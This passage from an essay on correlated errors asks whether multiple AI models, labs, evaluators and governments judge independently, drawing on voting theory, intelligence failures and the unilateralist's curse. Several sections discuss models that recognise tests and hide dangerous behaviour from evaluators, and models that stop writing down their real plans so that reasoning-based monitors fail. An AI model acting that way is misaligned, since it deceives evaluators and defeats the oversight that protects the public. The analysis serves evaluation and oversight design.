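For example, suppose voters have a competence of 0.75, a margin of 0.5, and copy the leader 20% of the time. Training them to a competence of 0.80 would raise their margin by 0.1. By the formula, reducing their copying by 0.1 × 0.8 / 1.5, or about 5.3 percentage points, would help just as much. To check this, suppose the leader is wrong. A trained voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An untrained voter who copies only 14.7% of the time is right with probability 0.853 × 0.75, which is also about 0.64.

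Karge derives the threshold by assuming a leader who is always wrong, so the comparison leaves out what happens when the leader is right. In that case, the trained voter is right 84% of the time and the other voter 79%. This five-point gap matters little in a very large group, whose majority is nearly certain to be right whenever the leader is right. It does matter in a group of seven, and at Karge's threshold the more competent group performs better unless the leader is always wrong.

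The guaranteed minimum is also very low for small groups. For seven independent voters with a competence of 0.6, Karge's formula guarantees a success rate of only 13%, although their majority is right 71% of the time. Karge's threshold is therefore more useful for electorates than for AI labs, but it does show that a small reduction in copying can help as much as a fair amount of training.

### What tests of AI models have found

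Researchers can measure correlated errors among AI models by giving many models the same questions and comparing their answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already chosen a label, and Kohli treated the most common one as the right answer.

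The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models had 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli repeated the experiment on two more sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. The effective number of votes was always between 1.9 and 2.5, and it hardly changed when Kohli reworded the instructions. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.46.

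In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Test | Best model | Majority vote | Majority vote if errors were independent |
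|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI (9 models) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI (9 models) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation, AlphaNLI (9 models) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing an answer, RewardBench (9 models) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law (15 models) | 90.5% | 84.3% | About 98% |

Kohli simulated the independent votes in the first four rows, allowing for some questions being harder than others. The last figure follows from the 15 models' separate accuracies, without allowing for differences in question difficulty.

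The majority vote beat eleven of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average of 74.6%, so it would help someone who had no idea which model was best. Manrique and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The weakest model was right only 57.7% of the time, so some of the gap between the vote and the best model probably comes from weighting weak models equally. But weak models can't explain why the vote fell so far short of 98%, since that figure already includes them.

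They also point out that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore poor evidence of collective knowledge, and one member having the right answer wouldn't help a group that can't recognise it.

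Giving better models more weight didn't solve the problem either. Kohli tried several weighting methods, including some that used the correct answers to set the weights. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and one with independent errors. Log-odds weights for experts are optimal only if the experts' errors are independent, so we should not expect them to solve the problem for models whose errors are correlated.

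Some of the apparent agreement between models may come from ambiguous questions. When people disagree about how to label a pair of sentences, the most common label may only be the most popular reading, and nine models that all choose another may not be wrong. Kohli acknowledges this, but found that the models had only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimated that ten people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, though this comparison somewhat favours people because their own majority defines the right answer.

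### Different companies, similar mistakes

In Kohli's test, the errors of models from different companies were only slightly more independent than those of models from the same company. The average correlation was about 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were the closest, at 0.60. Choosing only the best model from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

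Earlier research points in the same direction. Kohli reports that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models and found that on some tests, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models gave similar answers whoever had built them. Similar answers alone are weak evidence of shared mistakes, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy, and still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, models will become less useful as checks on one another even as each new generation becomes more reliable.

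The correlation between models' errors also depends on the task. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 fairly small models in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. On rough numerical estimates, such as how many of something a country has, shared errors accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A team of five different models made better estimates than any of its members, but on questions with one right answer, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member.

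A mixed panel of models may be more useful for estimating the probability that a new model causes harm than for voting on whether it is safe. When some members estimate too high and others too low, averaging cancels part of the error. A vote discards the size of each member's error, so errors can't cancel in this way.

### From models to the labs that build them

These experiments measure how models answer test questions, but labs are groups of people who run private tests, argue about the results and decide what to release. Two labs' models could share most of their mistakes about sentence pairs while the labs themselves made quite different mistakes about safety. To find out whether the labs' errors are independent, we have to look at what the labs share.

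Models' errors can affect labs' decisions fairly directly, because AI models now commonly grade other models' answers, which are too numerous for people to read. If seven labs each use their own model to grade safety tests, and the graders' errors are as correlated as in Kohli's experiment, the seven graders have only about 2.1 effective votes. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, so a grader may be most lenient about the flaws it shares.

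The labs also use similar methods and data. They all train large neural networks on text, much of it from the same public websites, and then adjust them by rewarding good answers. If this process sometimes produces a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, it may do so at several labs at once. Each lab could then test its model carefully, without talking to the others, and reach the same false conclusion that its model behaves well.

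Staff carry beliefs from one lab to another. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and researchers still move between the leading companies. Someone who came to believe at one lab that a certain warning sign is harmless will probably ignore it at the next. These moves also spread good ideas, and a lab that hired nobody from its rivals would probably be less competent.

Public benchmarks make labs' results comparable, but labs that rely on the same benchmark also share its flaws. If a biology benchmark contains only textbook questions and leaves out the practical problems that stop most people from growing a pathogen, the labs that rely on it will all misjudge how much help their models give, and in the same direction. Their errors would be more independent if they used private tests, especially tests designed by different people.

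Outside evaluators can be opinion leaders in the formal model's exact sense, since a lab that adopts an evaluator's verdict without examining the raw results is copying it. Few organisations have the skills and access to test the most capable AI models, so the same ones, such as METR and Apollo Research, have tested models from several labs. Government evaluators could also be opinion leaders in this sense.

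The labs' published safety frameworks may be the most important common cause, because they determine which dangers anyone looks for. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. All three list dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and commit the lab to stronger safeguards once a model has them. If every framework omits a danger, no lab has to test for it. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, the other labs could have kept testing for it or taken the decision as a reason to stop.

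Labs also have the same financial reason to dismiss alarming results. They would still catch some of one another's mistakes if they dismissed results about different models, but not if they all dismissed the kind of alarm that would be most expensive to act on.

A common cause can still be worth having if it makes everyone more competent. If seven labs each use an independent test that is 70% accurate, their majority is right 87.4% of the time. If they all switch to the same test, they lose all their independence, but their majority is right more often if that test is more than 87.4% accurate. Less correlated errors are therefore not enough reason for two labs to use different methods.

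Measuring the correlation between labs' judgments directly would be hard, because the labs would all have to judge the same cases, and Kohli's estimates took about 200 questions to become stable. Labs could judge that many narrow questions, such as whether particular instructions would work in a laboratory, but probably not that many decisions to release models. Until someone collects such a record, the model experiments give us reason to suspect that labs' errors are correlated, but we don't know how strongly.

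### Progress where the other labs are stuck

Shared errors do less damage when labs are searching for a solution that everybody can recognise than when they decide by majority vote, because only one lab has to find it. Suppose seven labs each have a 20% chance of finding a safeguard that stops a certain attack. If their attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 79% of the time. If half the time they all use the same approach and succeed or fail together, and otherwise their attempts are independent, the figure is about 50%, still much higher than one lab's 20%.

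Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar difference with copies of a single model. On school mathematics problems, one copy was right 34.3% of the time. With 30 copies, at least one was right 54.4% of the time, but taking a vote among them produced almost none of that improvement. A team needs some way to check the answers before it can benefit from a correct one that loses the vote.

Hong and Page's theorem has a stronger requirement, that some member can always improve on any solution short of the best. A lab whose safeguard works by reading a model's written reasoning would be stuck if models stopped writing down what they really planned. Another lab might be able to continue if it had good tools for examining the network's internal workings. If all the labs relied on written reasoning, they would all be stuck at once.

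The leading labs differ in emphasis, so one can probably make progress on some problems where the others can't. But most work on several approaches to safety, and the differences between labs may be smaller than those between two teams in the same lab. A problem that no current approach makes progress on would be a counterexample to the theorem's premise, and making a far more capable AI safe could be such a problem.

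Labs may also become alike before they have made full use of their differences. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that groups find better solutions when they consider a variety of ideas for longer. They call this variety transient because the group must eventually settle on a solution.

Suppose one method for making models safe scores 70 today and could reach 75 with more work, while another scores 60 but could reach 90. If every lab adopts whatever scores best now, they all choose the first and nobody discovers what the second could do. If labs copy one another slowly, one of them may develop the second method enough for the others to see its value.

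Smaldino and colleagues find this pattern in several kinds of model. In one, players combine ingredients into potions that stop a virus, and a successful potion can serve as an ingredient in a later one. A population divided into small groups that met only occasionally did better than one where everyone saw all the results. In another model, an organisation learned more about the world when its members were slower to adopt its beliefs. Simple problems are an exception, since trial and error can solve them without much variety.

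Many things can slow copying, including sparse contact, reluctance to change and distrust of outsiders. Smaldino and colleagues add communication errors to the list, but simulations by Hankins and colleagues showed that these errors can harm diverse teams.

AI labs have some of these brakes, since they keep many methods secret and distrust one another's claims. But published papers and staff who change labs spread ideas quickly, and a lab under commercial pressure has little reason to persist with an approach that currently scores worse. Regulators or customers could also reduce variety by requiring every lab to use the same safeguard before anyone had tried the alternatives. A rule that specified the result but let labs choose the method would preserve more variety.

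It doesn't follow that secrecy is good for AI safety. In the models, members share an aim, agree on how good each solution is and willingly tell one another what they have found. Rival labs meet these conditions only partly. Slower copying also takes more time, so a better safeguard could arrive too late for the AI model it was meant for. Smaldino and colleagues mention the extra time but leave it out of their comparison.

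### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the labs said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

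It is unclear whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's cryptography discoveries are an example of two labs checking each other's work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, describes the discoveries as independent. But the statement doesn't say whether the labs found the same weaknesses or what either knew about the other's work, and the labs are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

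Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, relays a *New York Times* report whose sources say the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and banking apps. They say Anthropic had known about it since at least October and OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI already knew that a weakness existed and roughly where to look, its replication confirmed the finding but was not an independent discovery. If it knew nothing, the two labs independently found the same weakness in a method from the 1980s within a month or two of each other.

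That timing would suggest a common cause, probably that both labs' models had just become good enough at mathematics, perhaps through similar training. But the truth is also a common cause, in that two competent searchers can find the same weakness simply because it is there. The models' joint success is therefore weak evidence about whether they would also make the same *mistakes*, which is what the effective number of votes measures.

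Experts can check a mathematical argument directly, so a second discovery adds only a little to our confidence that the weakness is real. It is more useful for judging who else might find the weakness, because if two labs succeeded within a few months, a third with similar methods probably could too. The joint statement warns that American labs "are not the only research labs".

The overlap between two searches could also help estimate how many weaknesses remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one lab finds ten weaknesses and another finds eight, four of them the same. The first lab has found half of the second lab's eight, so if the searches were independent, it has probably found about half of all the weaknesses. The total would then be about 20. The labs have found 14 between them, so about six would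 remain.

The estimate would be badly wrong if the labs used similar methods. There might be 20 weaknesses that such methods can reveal and another 20 that they cannot. The two labs' results could be the same as if the second 20 did not exist, and we would think that six weaknesses remained when the true number was 26. A third lab with unusual methods would improve the estimate more than several more labs with the usual ones.

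We should count the labs' judgment that the public faces no immediate threat as closer to one vote than two, because Anthropic and OpenAI issued it in a joint statement after consulting closely with the government about what to disclose and when. Both companies also moved up their own systems' switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can't yet check the judgment because, as Johnson notes, neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or explained how badly the weaknesses damage them.

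If the labs publish how they searched, their failed attempts may be more informative than the successful ones. If two labs got stuck in different places, they would have good reason to keep searching separately, but if they got stuck in the same places, another search by either would be unlikely to find much the other had missed.

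## Whether agencies and states judge AI independently

If the leading AI labs tend to make the same mistakes, government agencies and foreign states might still catch some of those mistakes. Agreement among governments would be reassuring if each had judged independently. Lawyers have argued for about twenty years over how much weight such agreement deserves, because courts sometimes consult the laws of other countries.

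### What one state can learn from others

In the early 2000s the US Supreme Court cited foreign law in several constitutional cases, and Justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer publicly debated the practice. In *The Law of Other States* (2006), the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein defended it in a new way, by applying Condorcet's jury theorem to whole states. If most states have abolished a punishment because they believe it doesn't deter crime, each of their decisions is a vote for that belief. Dothan's *The optimal use of comparative law* summarises the argument as the claim that a decision several states have reached is probably correct, and so worth following.

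Posner and Sunstein think this works only if the states are well motivated and act on their own information. The states must also be similar in the relevant ways, since a rule that suits a rich country may not suit a poor one, and they must decide independently, without copying one another. *On Learning from Others*, a later reply to a critic, also cautions about systematically biased courts.

Mimicry can start a cascade, in which states ignore their own evidence because earlier states seem to agree. Suppose 21 states decide one after another on a question with two equally likely answers, and each state's own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. If a state's evidence balances what it can infer from earlier decisions, it trusts its own evidence. But once one answer leads by two, every later state does better to choose that answer, whatever its own evidence suggests. That answer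 is right with probability 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. If the 21 states had judged separately, their majority would have been right 97% of the time.

If the first two states agree, the other nineteen copy them. A court that sees all 21 states on one side may think the evidence is overwhelming, although it reflects the judgment of only two.

Posner and Sunstein's advice could cause this problem. A court that follows the majority probably improves its own decision, but later courts learn nothing from that decision. The court could avoid this by first publishing what it would have decided on its own evidence, and then joining the majority.

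The critic, Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz, wrote about Condorcet's influence on the American founders. Posner and Sunstein (2007) answered in *On Learning from Others* that this influence has no bearing on whether the theorem gives courts a reason to consult foreign law, which seems right. Edelman raises a harder problem in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. The mathematics is sound, but its meaning for the law depends on what it means for voters to be "more likely than not to vote correctly". It could mean, for example, that each state gets most questions right, or that most states are right about this particular question. In the second case, counting all the states only returns the majority that we had already assumed to be right.

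### Why overlapping agencies can catch errors

Several agencies within a single government often do similar work. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that this overlap makes government more reliable, though reformers tend to see it as waste. Landau had been on an airliner with a faulty rudder, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft.

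Overlap also lets people notice mistakes. Landau thought that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies his argument to the Pentagon, which often commits early to one design and one production line, and uses the F-35 fighter as its main example.

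Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985) and showed that a second agency can help even if its failures are partly correlated with the first's. Suppose two agencies each miss 10% of dangerous AI models. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous models get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% do, which is still clearly better than the 10% that get past one agency alone.

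This improvement could disappear if each agency takes less care because it expects the other to catch its mistakes. Each might then miss 20%. With the same correlation, 12% would get past both, so the country would be safer with one careful agency.

### Six agencies and some aluminium tubes

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. They said Iraq had biological weapons, and most of them said it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

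The nuclear judgment depended mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The tubes could have served as rotors in centrifuges for enriching uranium, or as casings for small rockets. The table shows what six agencies concluded.

| Agency | Purpose of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
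| National Security Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Rockets | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | No |
| *Post-war investigators* | *Rockets* | *No* |

If these had been six independent judges, each right 70% of the time, a vote of five to one would have meant a 97% chance that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

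The agencies' judgments about Iraq's metal tubes were far from independent. The CIA was more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because the Army's experts on conventional weapons thought they were a poor choice for rockets. But the Army's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket, which used tubes of exactly the same size and material. The Department of Energy had published those dimensions in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for. The National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency specialise in intercepted communications and imagery, so they probably had little evidence of their own about the tubes.

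The agencies also shared an assumption that Iraq would hide a nuclear programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq's programme was much larger than they had thought, and they were determined not to miss it again. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, many analysts treated this as a cover story, and so as further evidence of a nuclear programme. Analysts at different agencies could make this mistake without exchanging documents, because they had all learned the same lesson from 1991.

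The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its programme anyway. It relied partly on a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to be based on forged documents. Its analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say the opposite. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments, but the analyst's remark suggests that an agency can move towards the majority view without anyone asking it to.

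Nearly all the intelligence about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports. Three other sources seemed to confirm the story, but one later took back his account. The agency had labelled another a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts used it again in the October estimate.

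The agency's collectors did not try to check Curveball's honesty. They saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts, who found the story plausible because it fitted what they already believed. Overlapping checks fail in this way when each group relies on another to be careful.

Curveball's reports on biological weapons even influenced the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons, which he had said nothing about. A senior analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. The reports pushed them away from that view, since a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

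Western governments seemed to agree about the threat from Iraq partly because their services had shared so much intelligence. The Commission warns that when services exchange reports without naming the sources, several can unknowingly rely on the same person and appear to confirm one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

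This case still partly supports Landau's argument. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force (on Iraq's drones) all recorded dissents, which the Commission judged at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority view. A single merged agency might have recorded none. But nobody corrected the error that dissenters had detected about the tubes. When the CIA told senior officials about the disagreement, it described the correct explanation as a likely cover story.

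The Commission recommended a stronger central director and closer integration, but it also wanted more competition among analysts. These aims are compatible if agencies share their evidence and still write their conclusions separately.

### What the AI evaluators share

The AI equivalent of Curveball would be a test result that many governments repeat but only one organisation has checked. To find out how likely this is, we need to know where each government gets its evidence.

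The UK's AI Security Institute produces a lot of its own evidence. It studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the institute's main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. But the institute depends on companies for access to unreleased models, as it found when Anthropic declined to submit one. It also advertises that it has recruited senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who make it more competent but may bring the labs' assumptions with them.

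The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. In 2025 it examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. An American agency has an interest in that conclusion. However, anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so another government could repeat the tests without permission from DeepSeek or the United States, which is not possible with models that developers keep private.

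The EU AI Office relies more on documents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The office can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts, but it usually starts with developers' accounts of their own tests. If a test was faulty, an official may not notice even after reading the results carefully.

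These bodies also work together. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and an international network of institutes has since run joint exercises in several languages. In May and June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings, a joint statement with Germany on understanding AI's risks, and the release of more of its evaluation software. A small institute that uses this software will probably do better work than it could alone. But if the software's default time limit is too short for a model to finish a task, every institute that keeps the default will underestimate that model.

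A joint test with one agreed verdict should count as one vote, however many countries took part. Two institutes that use the same software but choose different tasks come closer to casting two votes. A government can also confirm another's finding without looking for it separately, as Britain's cybersecurity agency did with the recent cryptographic weaknesses after an American briefing. This kind of confirmation can expose a bad argument, but it reveals little about what both governments have missed.

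### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators that share no staff, software or data could still make the same mistake, because they all test the same model. If the model behaves well only when its inputs look like a test, every evaluator can wrongly conclude that it behaves well in general.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK institute reported that in nearly every case, a new model had considered that it might be in a test. Evaluators can therefore no longer treat its behaviour in a test as a reliable sample of its behaviour elsewhere, though the finding doesn't mean that the model behaved differently. A model may also behave worse when it thinks a situation isn't real, which would lead evaluators to overestimate the danger.

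Suppose three agencies would each catch a dangerous model 80% of the time if it behaved naturally. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases. Now suppose that 30% of dangerous models recognise any test and hide the problem. All three agencies would miss those models, which raises the chance that they all miss a dangerous model to about 31%, and using ten agencies would lower it only to about 30%.

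The result is very different if recognition depends on the particular test. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of recognizing each agency's test. Each agency then catches 56% of dangerous models, and all three miss the same dangerous model about 8.5% of the time. With ten agencies, the chance that all of them miss it falls to about three in 10,000. It therefore matters a great deal whether the tests resemble each other. Shared software might leave the same clues in all of them, such as an unusually tidy set of files or a familiar way of phrasing the task.

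Evaluators can also use evidence that doesn't come from staged tests. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. A model that behaves well when it detects an audit may still misbehave in ordinary use. It would therefore be better for one agency to audit and another to investigate incidents than for both to audit, although the investigator would find the problem only after release.

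### Europe, America and China on the same question

The EU, the United States and China differ on whether a company must satisfy a public authority about a powerful new model before people can use it. The EU makes developers assess the model and document what they find, but doesn't require them to wait for approval. The American framework for testing hacking abilities is voluntary. Since 2023, China has required security assessments and registration for many AI services that could influence public opinion, and its rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

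The three governments that reached different answers have some separate evidence, since each can learn more about the companies on its own territory. But all of them can read the same research papers, benchmark scores and company reports, and nothing in their rules suggests that they differ because one government has measured a danger that the others haven't.

Values and interests explain more of the differences between Chinese, American and EU rules on AI. China's rules are partly about political speech, which the American government has much less power to restrict. The United States has many of the leading developers and a strong interest in keeping them ahead. The EU mostly uses models from elsewhere, so strict rules burden its own companies less. China wants its developers to catch up, but also to control what their products output.

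We can learn very little from these disagreements about who is right about the dangers. Suppose two governments both think there is a 2% chance that releasing a model will lead to a serious attack. If one accepts a risk of up to 5% and the other no more than 1%, they will make opposite decisions from the same belief. Two governments with different beliefs could also make the same decision. A court or agency that counted countries' rules as votes about danger, in the manner of Posner and Sunstein, would often be counting decisions based on different limits for acceptable risk.

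Agreement is more informative when it goes against the parties' interests. If American officials judged an American model dangerous, and Chinese officials tested it separately and agreed, the American verdict would be more persuasive than the Chinese one. If both governments judged only the other's models dangerous, we would learn almost nothing.

To separate evidence from values, we could ask officials in all three places to estimate a probability, such as how likely people with basic training are to complete a particular laboratory task with a model's help. If the officials gave similar estimates but still wanted different rules, their dispute would be about how much risk to accept. If their estimates differed, they could compare the data behind them.

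### Officials who ask the same AI

Officials increasingly use AI models in their work. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often consulted services such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. If officials in many countries do this when they assess AI, the same few models could become a shared source of error, much like an opinion leader whom every voter sometimes copies.

Shared AI advice can make a majority less accurate even if it makes every official more accurate. Suppose five officials in different countries are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If they all start following one model that is right 80% of the time, each official improves by ten percentage points, but their majority is now right only 80% of the time, a loss that checking the officials one at a time would not reveal.

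If they each followed a different model that was right 80% of the time, and the models' errors were independent, their majority would be right 94% of the time. In practice that figure would be lower, since Kohli found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

No study seems to have measured whether AI advice has made officials' judgments about AI more alike. Officials needn't repeat a model's mistakes, since they can ignore a bad answer, ask a colleague or notice that a summary has left something out. The effect also depends on what they ask for. An official who uses a model to translate a Chinese regulation gains evidence they would otherwise lack, but officials who ask whether the regulation works may all get the same opinion.

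The risk is greater when the question is about AI itself. An official in London and another in Brussels might both use a company's model to summarise evidence about that company's next model. If training had made the model slightly too favourable to its developer, both summaries would lean the same way, and this could affect both officials even if neither trusted the company.

Researchers could measure this fairly easily by giving officials from several countries the same questions with known answers and letting a randomly chosen half use an AI model. They could then compare how often pairs of officials within each half made the same mistake.

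### What would show independence

Separate offices and separate laws are poor evidence of independence, since the American agencies had both in 2002. Knowing what each judgment about a model is based on would be more useful. Governments could disclose, at least to one another, which results came from their own tests, which from the developer and which from another government. The WMD Commission found that analysts often couldn't tell from CIA reports whether they were reading several sources or one source several times. A record of where each result came from would solve that problem for AI, and it needn't reveal how to misuse a model.

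Each institute could write down its verdict before seeing any other's, then exchange raw results with the others and revise. We would have the first verdicts, which show how correlated the institutes are, as well as the better final ones. This would also keep a cascade from hiding what later institutes had found for themselves.

None of this would reveal a blind spot that every institute shared. That requires a test with known answers. A separate team could build flaws into a set of models, such as a hidden willingness to help with one kind of cyberattack, and ask several institutes to find them. Suppose two institutes each find 80 of 100 planted flaws. If their errors are independent, they should miss about four of the same flaws. If they miss fifteen of the same flaws, the second institute has caught only five of the twenty that the first one missed, so it adds much less than its own score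 suggests.

The set should include models that hide their flaws when they recognise a test. It should also include flaws that no institute usually looks for, so the team planting them needs people from outside the institutes and the labs.

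## What changes when any one actor can decide alone

Even if we knew that several agencies or labs judged independently, we would still need to know how many of them must agree before something happens. Suppose seven AI labs each judge whether a kind of model is safe to release. Each has a 10% chance of approving a harmful model and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often a harmful model would be released and a safe one blocked, depending on how many approvals a release requires.

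| Approvals needed | Harmful models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one suffices) | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 (majority) | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 (all must agree) | 0.00001% | 52% |

The labs judge equally well in every row. If any one of them can release a model, all seven have to be right to stop a harmful one, which happens only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If all must agree, all seven have to be right to release a safe one, so they block 52% of safe models.

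If releasing a harmful model is again 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the labs should release a model only when the odds that it is safe are better than 20 to 1. Each lab's odds of being right are 9 to 1, so if safe and harmful models are equally common, a vote of four to three for release gives odds of only 9 to 1 that the model is safe, while five to two gives 729 to 1. The labs should therefore require five approvals. Requiring all seven would be best only if releasing a harmful model were more than 59,000 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

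### When independence increases the risk

When labs make errors independently, their majority judgment is more reliable, but a harmful model is also more likely to be released if one lab's approval is enough. Suppose the labs share a single test half the time, so that they are all right or all wrong together, and otherwise judge independently.

| Rule | Independent | Shared test half the time | Always shared |
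|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Majority | 0.27% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All must agree | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 10% |

The figures are the chance that a harmful model gets out. If all seven labs always make the same judgment, the rule makes no difference. Someone who wants labs to use different safety tests should therefore first ask whether one lab's mistake is enough to cause the harm.

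Independent tests are worse than a shared test only if a single failure causes most of the damage, as in the example of the ten banks. This might happen if one model put instructions for a weapon online. Otherwise the expected harm is the same. The average number of harmful releases is 0.7 in every column, because labs that share a test all release a harmful model when the test is wrong.

### The unilateralist's curse

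*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. When any one of them can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, released about two dozen rabbits, reportedly thinking that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

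In their model, an initiative has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error. Each acts if their own estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1, so the initiative is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with seven it is 70%. The average of the seven estimates would be above zero only 0.4% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem because the average estimate improves as the group grows, while the highest estimate gets further above the truth.

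The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an initiative. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the member most pessimistic about it decides whether it is blocked.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so. One way they suggest is to share evidence and reasoning, although sharing the information is sometimes itself the dangerous act, and people may still disagree afterwards.

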